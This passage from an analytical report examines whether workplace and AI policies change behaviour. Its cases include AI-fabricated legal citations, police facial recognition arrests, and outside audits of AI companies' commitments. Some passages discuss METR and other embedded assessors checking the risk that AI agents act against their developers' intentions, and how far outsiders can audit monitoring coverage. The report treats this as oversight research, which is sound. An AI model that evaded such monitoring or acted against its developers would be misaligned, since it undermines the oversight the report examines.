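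An organisation's motives for adopting a policy may also influence how well it works. Fulford and Doherty cite a 2002 British government survey in which 67 per cent of organisations with a security policy gave "good practice" as their main reason for having one, while only 7 per cent had introduced it to make employees aware of security issues. A policy introduced for reasons other than informing employees may well have little effect on how they behave.

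A simpler explanation is that the survey was too small. The 2002 working paper, which seems to draw on the same survey, reports 208 valid answers to 2,838 questionnaires, and 76 per cent of the respondents had a policy. That makes about 158 organisations with a policy and 50 without. Suppose that half of those without a policy had a certain type of breach. For an 80 per cent chance of a significant result, the share among those with a policy would have to be lower by about

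2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 158) ≈ 0.22,

so it would have to fall from 50 to about 28 per cent. If policies cut the share by a fifth, to 40 per cent, the survey would have had only about one chance in four of detecting it. An effect as large as those of the better workplace safety programmes could easily have gone unnoticed.

The answers may also be inaccurate, because a policy can change how many breaches an organisation notices and records. The low response rate is another problem, since managers with something to hide had a reason not to reply. When Heikkila asked some participants why so few answer surveys about security, one wrote, "we don't want to advertise our vulnerabilities", and several others mentioned fear of exposure.

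Heikkila's own survey had the same weaknesses. She invited 1,123 members of a legal technology association, mostly in the United States, and received 88 valid answers. She also found no significant relationship between having a policy and the number or severity of breaches. Some types of breach were too rare for the survey to detect an effect. Only 3 of 84 firms, for example, reported any hacking in the past two years. Firms whose policies covered more issues reported more theft (a correlation of 0.38), but with so many comparisons, this result could be chance. Firms with thorough policies may also notice more thefts because they keep better track of their laptops.

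She also found that most of the law firms had not written their policies in response to a breach, so reverse causation probably didn't hide a large benefit of the policies at those firms.

Waddell's *A Study of the Effect of Information Security Policies* repeated the comparison in higher education in 2013 and again found no significant relationship. It also tested security awareness programmes and policy enforcement, and neither was significantly related to breaches. However, few of the institutions made much use of awareness training and many admitted that they didn't enforce their policies consistently, so there may have been too few well-run programmes to compare with the rest.

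None of the three surveys found a significant result, which makes it unlikely that merely having a security policy halved the number of breaches that managers knew about. The policies may still have had some effect, because all three surveys relied on managers' recollections and at least two were small. The same survey would be harder to run on AI use policies today, because fewer large employers lack one. In Littler's 2026 survey, 79 per cent of large employers had a formal AI policy, so a sample of 208 would include only about 44 without one.

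## Incidents at organisations that already had rules

Surveys can count violations but rarely show how any one happened. A few organisations have had to explain publicly what went wrong, mostly because the mistake appeared in a court document and a judge or senator asked. Their accounts are detailed enough to suggest which of the five links failed.

### A law firm with training and a second check

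On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, discovered that the motion contained invented and misquoted court decisions and other legal sources. Andrew Dietderich, the head of Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice, apologised to the judge in a letter on 18 April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces most of the letter.

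The firm's written rules were stricter than most. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked whether they had. The firm taught them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its office manual required them to check every citation independently. It had a separate process for reviewing citations, whether or not AI was involved.

The policy existed and covered the case. Ignorance of the policy is an unlikely explanation given the training, though people can complete a module without remembering much of it. Dietderich said the firm's lawyers did not follow the policy, which is a failure at the fourth link, but he didn't explain why. This was an emergency motion, so whoever drafted it may not have had time to check every citation, which would be a failure at the third link. If so, more training would not have helped. Law360's *Sullivan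 & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* reports that the firm is considering changes to both training and review.

The citation review seems to have failed at the fifth link. Dietderich wrote that it did not identify the false citations, which suggests that somebody carried it out and missed them. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across several documents, including wrong page and volume numbers that were apparently human mistakes. So the review was probably weak or hurried for all kinds of errors. That matters more once lawyers use AI, because an invented quotation misleads the judge about the law, which is more serious than a wrong page number.

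In the Above the Law article, Joe Patrice suspects that people read less critically when AI does more of the drafting and they join the work later. Practical drift would predict something similar, but Dietderich's letter contains no evidence about how the firm's habits had changed. The firm reread its other filings in the case and found clerical mistakes but no further AI errors.

Boies Schiller had submitted AI errors of its own the year before, and later missed some in a filing by lawyers it was working with. It may have caught its opponent's errors here because lawyers have more to gain from finding an opponent's mistakes than a colleague's.

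### Two judges and their remedies

In the summer of 2025, two US federal judges issued orders containing AI errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey released an opinion in a securities lawsuit that misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and included quotations that did not appear in them. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued an order against a state law on the teaching of diversity that attributed made-up text to the law and named people who had nothing to do with the case. In October, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to them, both judges explained what had happened. The table draws mainly on their letters, Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025).

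| | Judge Neals | Judge Wingate |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern, with ChatGPT | A law clerk, with Perplexity |
| Rule on AI use by staff | A spoken ban, and the law school had its own | Reportedly none |
| How the order got out | Chambers released an early draft that had skipped review | Chambers released an early draft that had skipped review |
| Who pointed out the errors | Lawyers for the defence | Lawyers for the defence |
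| What the judge changed | A written ban, and a stricter review of opinions | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Wingate's office had no rules about generative AI, but the evidence is weak. His letter says only that he had no rules about litigants' use of AI, and it doesn't mention whether he had a rule for staff. If he had none, the AI policy failed at the first step.

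The intern probably knew that using ChatGPT was forbidden, because Neals wrote that he had told staff, including interns, about his ban, and the law school had a strict ban of its own. The failure was therefore probably at the fourth link, not at the second, as it would have been if the intern had never heard the spoken rule. Writing the ban down will help if a future intern hasn't heard of it, and it will make discipline easier, but it offers little protection against someone willing to ignore two bans.

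The ban's exact scope is also unclear. Neals exempts common research tools because he considers their AI functions unavoidable. Even his chambers' citation checker uses AI, so his clerks have to verify its results.

Both chambers also required every draft to go through several levels of review, and both broke that rule. If staff had followed it, neither order would have come out when it did, regardless of what the intern and the clerk did with AI. The judges assume that the review would have caught the errors. It might have, but Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review failed to catch that firm's errors.

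Wingate's remedy is better suited to what went wrong. It works whether or not anybody admits to using AI, and nobody can print a case that doesn't exist. A clerk about to publish an order can also see that it hasn't been checked if no printouts are attached. An extra stage of review without a visible sign like this would be as easy to skip as the old stages were.

Still, the printouts would not have exposed the worst errors in Wingate's own order, because the wording of a state law and the names of the parties don't come from cited cases. He depends on the second clerk to catch such errors. A false quotation from a real case will also go unnoticed unless somebody reads the printout.

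Some judges and law professors think that Neals drew the wrong lesson and that courts would gain more by embracing AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Susan Tanner, a law professor at the University of Louisville, told The Washington Times that written policies aren't enough without continuing training. The Sullivan & Cromwell incident, six months later, suggests that training has limits too, though two compulsory modules are less than the continuing training Tanner wanted.

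### Samsung and KPMG

Samsung banned generative AI in response to leaks. It gave employees access to ChatGPT in 2023 and, after several leaks of sensitive data, limited how much they could enter (SamMobile, 2025). Such a limit reduces how much a single paste can reveal, but it doesn't stop anyone from pasting. The ban came just over a month after an engineer reportedly uploaded sensitive information (Fortune, 2023). Samsung told staff they could lose their jobs for breaking its security policies, and later described the ban as temporary.

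It isn't clear what Samsung had told staff about chatbots before the leaks, so the failure could be at the first link or the second. An engineer may know that source code is secret without realising that using a chatbot sends it to another company.

The ban lasted in some form for years, and employees mainly used Samsung's own AI model, Gauss, until the company relaxed the limits in 2025. In June 2026 the division that makes its phones and televisions allowed ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. Samsung is also introducing ChatGPT Enterprise, a business version with controls on data and user access, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. AI News lists software development among the planned uses.

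A Samsung engineer who pastes source code into the approved version of ChatGPT today may be following the rules, though pasting it into ChatGPT in 2023 caused an incident. Samsung has changed where the code goes more than what its engineers do. This repairs the third link, because people who want help with code now have a permitted way to get it. Samsung doesn't seem to have published a count of leaks, so it is unclear whether they have fallen. The absence of news stories since 2023 is poor evidence that they have, because a company that finds a leak has no reason to announce it.

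Incidents outside the courts are generally harder to trace. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026) describes how, in June 2026, a large report on AI by the advisory firm KPMG turned out to contain many AI hallucinations. The firm's checks evidently failed, but that could have happened at any of the five links. To find out which, one would need to know what KPMG's rules required and what the people who wrote the report did. Reliable accounts of companies outside law changing their AI rules after an incident in 2026 are also hard to find. Such companies can often correct a document without giving the kind of explanation that a law firm must give after misleading a judge.

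### Reasons to praise the rules

An organisation explaining an incident has good reason to say that its rules were sound and somebody broke them. Dietderich called his firm's policies "clear and rigorous" in a letter to a judge who could have penalised the firm. If he had written that the firm's deadlines made its checking rule impossible to follow, he would have been blaming the firm. Organisations in this position will therefore tend to place failures at the fourth link, even when the cause lies at the third or the fifth.

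Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a Delaware lawyer who submitted nonexistent quotations attributed to real cases. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, so he almost certainly knew its AI policy. The firm had also trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, as Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026) confirms.

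The court had asked the firm for its written AI policies and a record of how it had communicated them, according to the law firm Steptoe. It isn't certain that the answers saved the firm from a penalty. But other firms will notice what the court asked for, and a firm without a policy would have had nothing to send. This roughly matches Edelman's theory, in which documents and training records count in an organisation's favour even when they didn't prevent the mistake.

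ComplexDiscovery describes an appeal in which a firm responsible for fabricated citations told the court about an AI policy but never produced it.

Dietderich's account may still be right. An outsider could test it with the document's history, which would show who opened the motion, when, and for how long. If the person checking citations had 20 minutes for a long motion, it would be true but misleading to say that the lawyers didn't follow the policy.

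### The incidents that never happened

Public records of incidents leave out the ones that policies prevented. Suppose a large firm makes 2,000 AI-assisted filings a year, and 1 per cent of them, or 20, would contain a false citation if nobody checked. The checks its policy requires catch 19, and an opponent spots the last one. A small firm without a policy makes 100 such filings, one of which contains a false citation that an opponent also spots. Each firm has one incident on its public record, even though the large firm's policy prevented 95 per cent of the incidents it would otherwise have had.

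It is also unsurprising that many incidents occur at organisations with rules, because many organisations have rules. In Littler's survey, 68 per cent of employers had a formal AI policy. If a policy halves an employer's incidents, and employers with and without one use AI equally, the share of all incidents that occur at employers with a policy is

0.68 × 0.5 / (0.68 × 0.5 + 0.32) ≈ 0.52,

or about half. Once 90 per cent of employers have a policy, the share rises to 82 per cent. News stories about companies that had a policy and still got it wrong will become more common as policies spread, even if the policies work well.

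A single case can refute a claim that something always works. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion is enough to show that tracked, compulsory training doesn't guarantee that lawyers check their citations.

### Counting false citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented citations. It had around 90 entries in the spring of 2025 (Mukunda, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*), 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*), and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

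Most entries have nothing to do with anyone's workplace rules, so their growth doesn't prove that the AI policies many law firms adopted over the same period failed. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, went through the 1,492 American entries in October. In 885 of them the person at fault was representing themselves, and 587 involved a lawyer. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 British entries to people or companies without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers. Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so an entry doesn't prove that anybody used AI.

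The American entries that involve lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. Such a count is the product of how much lawyers use AI, the risk of each use and the share of incidents detected. It grew about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. If lawyers used AI three times as much and courts noticed five times as large a share of the false citations, that growth would require no change in the risk of each use. These multipliers are invented, but both use and detection have surely risen. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) urges lawyers to check their opponents' citations as well as their own, and *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) offers an automated checker for this.

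More recently, the number of new cases has fallen. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better AI models and tools rather than to law firms' policies.

Part of the fall may also be due to delays in adding cases to the database. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database had only 712 entries at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about a quarter of those 944 later. If a similar share is missing from the third quarter of 2026, its true figure is about 500, which is more than the first quarter's 462.

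The database's growth rate is a rough check that doesn't depend on when courts decided the cases. The database gained about five entries a day from mid-May to 10 October 2026, then three to four a day until late November. This suggests some of the decline is real, unless Charlotin has been searching less.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers instead of relying on complaints. It conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. That is more than 1.3 in every 1,000 references from that year, because the 111 million also include references from other years. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of the invented ones.

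Courts could likewise check a random sample of lawyers' filings each year to see whether every cited case exists and contains the quoted words. If firms also disclosed when their AI policies took effect, researchers could use a difference-in-differences estimate to test whether the policies reduced errors.

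## Outside checks of published AI commitments

Outsiders can sometimes compare what an organisation wrote about AI with evidence of what it did, without waiting for an incident. The check on police facial recognition comes closest to testing an ordinary AI use policy, because departments have rules for their own officers. Other checks concern a New York City law on hiring software and promises that AI companies made to the White House, and they show more about how hard it is to verify written commitments than about how employees respond to a policy.

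### Arrests on a software match

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a large photo collection and returns the most similar faces. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* that US police departments are adopting it despite evidence that it is unreliable and racially biased. Some departments therefore require officers to corroborate a match with other evidence, such as fingerprints or phone records, before making an arrest.

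In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation into whether police officers corroborated facial recognition matches before arresting people. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, reproduces the article. Reporters identified 75 police departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to an arrest. The records from 17 of those departments were too sparse to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Nearly two-thirds of the other 23 departments had arrested people without independent evidence.

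*AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the number is 15 departments in 12 states and that these arrests often broke the department's own rules. Officers wrote most of these records before any reporter asked about corroboration, so the records are less likely than survey answers to be biased in the department's favor. They don't show whether the officers who broke a rule knew about it.

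The two-thirds figure is uncertain. The share of departments that made uncorroborated arrests would be 38 per cent (15 out of 40) if all 17 departments with sparse records always corroborated their matches, and 80 per cent if none of them did. The 23 departments behind it are also a tiny sample and may not be typical, since Clearview AI, which makes facial recognition software, has told potential investors that 3,100 US departments use its tools.

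The investigation also counted departments rather than arrests. A department that made 200 arrests and skipped corroboration once counts the same as one that never corroborated anything. The results show that violations occur in many departments, but not how often officers break the rule or whether they would corroborate less without it.

The Post found eight wrongful arrests. It warned that these "are probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments don't have to disclose when they use the software (quoted in Newser's *A Growing Problem*, 2025). The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts at least 14.

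### Detroit's three versions of the rule

Three of the known wrongful arrests took place in Detroit, which has tightened its rules more than once. The city's police commissioners had not yet approved a policy on facial recognition when police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019. They approved one that September, which limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and allowed investigators to use a match only as a lead.

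Police arrested Robert Williams four months later, in January 2020, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. The new policy would not have allowed a facial recognition search for such a crime, but the search had taken place in March 2019, and nobody seems to have reconsidered the cases already under way. A detective had put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and shown it to a security contractor, who picked him although she had seen the thief only on video.

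In February 2023 police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. Software had matched her face, and the victim had then picked her photograph from a line-up. The policy allowed the software search because the crime was violent.

The police in both cases had a match and a witness, but the line-up was poor corroboration because the software had already selected somebody who looked like the suspect. A witness who is only guessing will pick a particular innocent person from six photographs one time in six. Witnesses will pick that person far more often if he or she is the closest lookalike in a collection of many thousands. Officers could therefore corroborate every match with a line-up and still arrest innocent people, which is a failure at the fifth link.

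Detroit's June 2024 settlement with Williams bars police from arresting somebody solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. It also requires training and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years. The city paid Williams $300,000, according to the AI Incident Database.

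Nobody seems to have published a comparison of Detroit's arrests before and after the settlement. Even if no further wrongful arrest has come to light, that would be weak evidence that the new rule works. Detroit had three known cases in the five years before the settlement, or 0.6 a year. If that rate had not changed, the city would still have about a 23 per cent chance of going from June 2024 to December 2026 without another. A second audit, of warrants issued since the settlement, would be much more informative because it would include uncorroborated arrests that never made the news.

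### Promises to the White House

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety and security of their AI and on earning public trust. Nobody was responsible for monitoring whether the companies kept these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024 (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

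The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report security flaws. A company scored a point if its own documents showed that it had met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, then settled their differences with the other authors.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76 per cent of the scores. About half the final scores were points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the wording of the commitments, which include "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" without further detail.

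The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it. Eleven companies scored zero in this area, but some of them largely don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect.

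A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. Suppose every company met 80 per cent of the indicators but published evidence for only two-thirds of those. The average score would be

0.8 × 0.67 ≈ 0.53,

which is the average they found. Silence is especially likely on weight security, because a detailed account of a company's defences could help an attacker.

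Other scores may be too high. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own accounts, much as California's safety inspectors often read only the employer's document. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although Meta's encryption prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Companies that make no audio or image models got the points for labelling such content automatically, which helped raise the average for that area to 92 per cent.

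The study also has no baseline from before the commitments. Every company published information about what its models could do, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group scored higher because its practices already fitted the commitments better.

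No study from 2026 seems to have repeated this scoring. The nearest equivalent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, so METR could see evidence that Wang and colleagues couldn't. But METR didn't score the companies' promises, so the two reports can't show whether companies have become better at keeping their promises.

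### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used software that it covers. Eighteen reports would mean 90 per cent compliance if only 20 of the employers used such software, but 9 per cent if 200 did.

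*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the software's score is the sole factor, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule the other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that it is exempt because its recruiters also read every application. An outsider would have to watch the recruiters to find out whether they do so or simply follow the score.

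The students may also have missed some reports. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 public audits by early November 2024, but the audits were hard to locate.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had the same difficulty recognising violations when employers disclosed nothing. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance checks.

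The state auditors also re-examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. These instances are only "possible" because the auditors hadn't established that the law covered each company. DCI Consulting reports in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

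Even a published audit may reveal little about whether applicants are treated fairly. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio, keep using the software and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

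### Assessors inside AI companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting outside assessors work inside the company, where they may see evidence that a study of public documents would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, is one of the assessors and so has an interest in the argument, but outsiders can hardly check such procedures by testing the model alone.

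Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that assessors "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the proposal and argues that METR could not do this. Gyges considers METR too small for the job. Some METR staff also have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

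Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would have "employee-like access" and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work with Anthropic equipment and have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings, but can remove information in certain categories and decides for itself what belongs in them.

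These terms are better than METR's earlier ones, which let Anthropic block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those earlier terms. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, which relied solely on the company's internal report.

With the new access, METR checked a judgement in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report against the early warning threshold the company had set for the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

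METR had also read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company was more certain than it was.

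METR's willingness to publish this conclusion counts somewhat against Gyges's view that METR can't be a meaningful check. Readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was able to disclose the removal and describe in general terms what was missing.

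### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access". OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Each has a limited subject. METR, for instance, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

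Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms of the two pilots. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The table compares both pilots with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
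|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in categories agreed beforehand | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses |
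| Can the assessor disclose that this affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full report, including anything OpenAI removes from the public version, so the committee could act on a violation that the public never hears about.

Apollo's rules on talking to employees matter most for finding out whether people follow a written policy. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team skips a compulsory safety review when a deadline is close. If the team keeps no record of skipped reviews and OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

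NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo, an outside assessor, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that assessors also can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

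By early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

An assessor with good access could measure compliance quite precisely. Suppose a company requires software to monitor every task its AI agents carry out. The assessor draws 300 tasks at random from the full logs and finds that the software monitored all of them. If the software had missed 1 per cent of tasks, the chance of drawing a sample with no missed tasks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the assessor can be fairly confident that it missed less than 1 per cent. But if the company withholds a tenth of the tasks from the logs, as many as 11 per cent of all tasks could be unmonitored. Staff may also follow rules more carefully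 while assessors are present, particularly if the visit lasts only six weeks.

The rule also has to be specific enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. This objection applies more to claims that a model is safe than to procedural rules. An auditor can find out who has permission to copy a model's weights, even if nobody can yet measure how likely the model is to undermine human control.

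### Compulsory audits from 2028

Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors voluntarily and can stop doing so. An Illinois law signed in July 2026, SB 315, requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first US state law to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

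Such audits could settle questions that Wang and colleagues had to leave open, such as whether a developer that publishes nothing about weight security restricts access to its weights. Repeating the same checks each year would show whether compliance was improving. The first year would provide only a baseline, which would overstate normal compliance if developers improved their procedures just before the audit.

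New York's experience suggests that the legal duty won't be enough. Auditors will need access to logs and staff as well as documents, and somebody will have to check the auditors' work, as the comptroller checked the city's. Otherwise the audit could become the kind of ceremony Michael Power described. Developers also have until 2028 to revise their written commitments, and replacing precise promises with vague ones would make the audits easier to pass.

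## Which features of a policy go with changed behaviour

A precise rule is easier to audit than a vague one, but people don't necessarily follow it better. Since nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of an employer's AI use policy, most of the evidence on individual policy features comes from factories, criminal justice, classrooms and computer security.

### Barriers

Safety engineers rank protective measures by how little they depend on people doing the right thing. The version from the US public health agency, CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, has five levels. The last column of the table applies them to the risk that the insurance broker's staff will put clients' data into public chatbots.

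| Level, from most to least effective | Example at work | Possible equivalent at the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Stop using a toxic chemical | Remove names and bank details from the files staff work on |
| Substitution | Print with plant-based ink | Supply a licensed assistant that keeps data inside the firm's systems |
| Engineering controls | Put up a protective barrier | Block public chatbots on company machines |
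| Administrative controls | Train workers, limit access | Write a rule and train staff in it |
| Protective equipment | Wear gloves | Offer a program that masks names, which staff must switch on |

A written policy belongs on the fourth level. The first three levels control a hazard "without significant human interaction", as CDC puts it, whereas a rule works only when people remember and obey it. If Maria works on 20 client files a day for 220 days a year and obeys the data rule 99 per cent of the time, she breaks it 44 times a year. A technical block doesn't depend on her memory, although somebody in IT has to maintain it.

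This ranking has good support in workplace safety. Dyreborg and colleagues found that engineering controls prevented more injuries than other approaches. They also found strong evidence that measures aimed at a whole group or organisation achieve more than attempts to change individuals. However, they rated only about a third of the studies they reviewed as high quality, and their search ended in July 2015.

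The crowd-work experiment offers more direct evidence about AI. Hurdles such as disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't end it. CDC says the best engineering controls are ones that users can't interfere with and that don't make the work harder. The hurdles were poor barriers by that standard, because workers could retype what they couldn't paste, and honest workers lost a convenience. Blocking public chatbots should work better if staff have another tool for the same job.

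Barriers are therefore the best-supported way to keep data out of the wrong tools. They do less for accuracy, because software can require Maria to open the client's file without ensuring that she reads it.

### Detection and punishment

Research on crime suggests that threatening dismissal achieves less than checking what people do, though it costs an employer less. Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. In Florida, young people did not offend noticeably less once they turned 18 and faced adult punishment.

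The main counter-example is California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Police arrested them about 20 per cent less often than similar people with one such conviction, but no employer can threaten a comparable penalty.

Detection must still have some consequence. In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, the imminent threat of even a short jail term gave people a strong incentive to pay overdue court fines. The consequence can also be informal, since people who are arrested may lose the respect of family and friends whatever the sentence. California's safety inspections fit this pattern, because employers' compliance improved after a first inspection even though the penalties were small.

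Tyler (2024) agrees in *Perceptual Deterrence* that certainty matters most, but reports that deterrence is a costly way to achieve "minor gains in compliance" and that cheaper approaches can work at least as well. Deterrence depends on the risk people perceive, so monitoring that staff don't know about can catch violations but can't deter them. Even publicity may not be enough, since ICML caught 506 reviewers with hidden phrases although the method was public knowledge.

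Research on computer security at work gives similar results. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, combined 25 studies of why employees comply with security policies. The table shows how strongly some of the factors were associated with compliance, where 0 means no association.

| Factor, as employees perceive it | Association with compliance |
|---|---|
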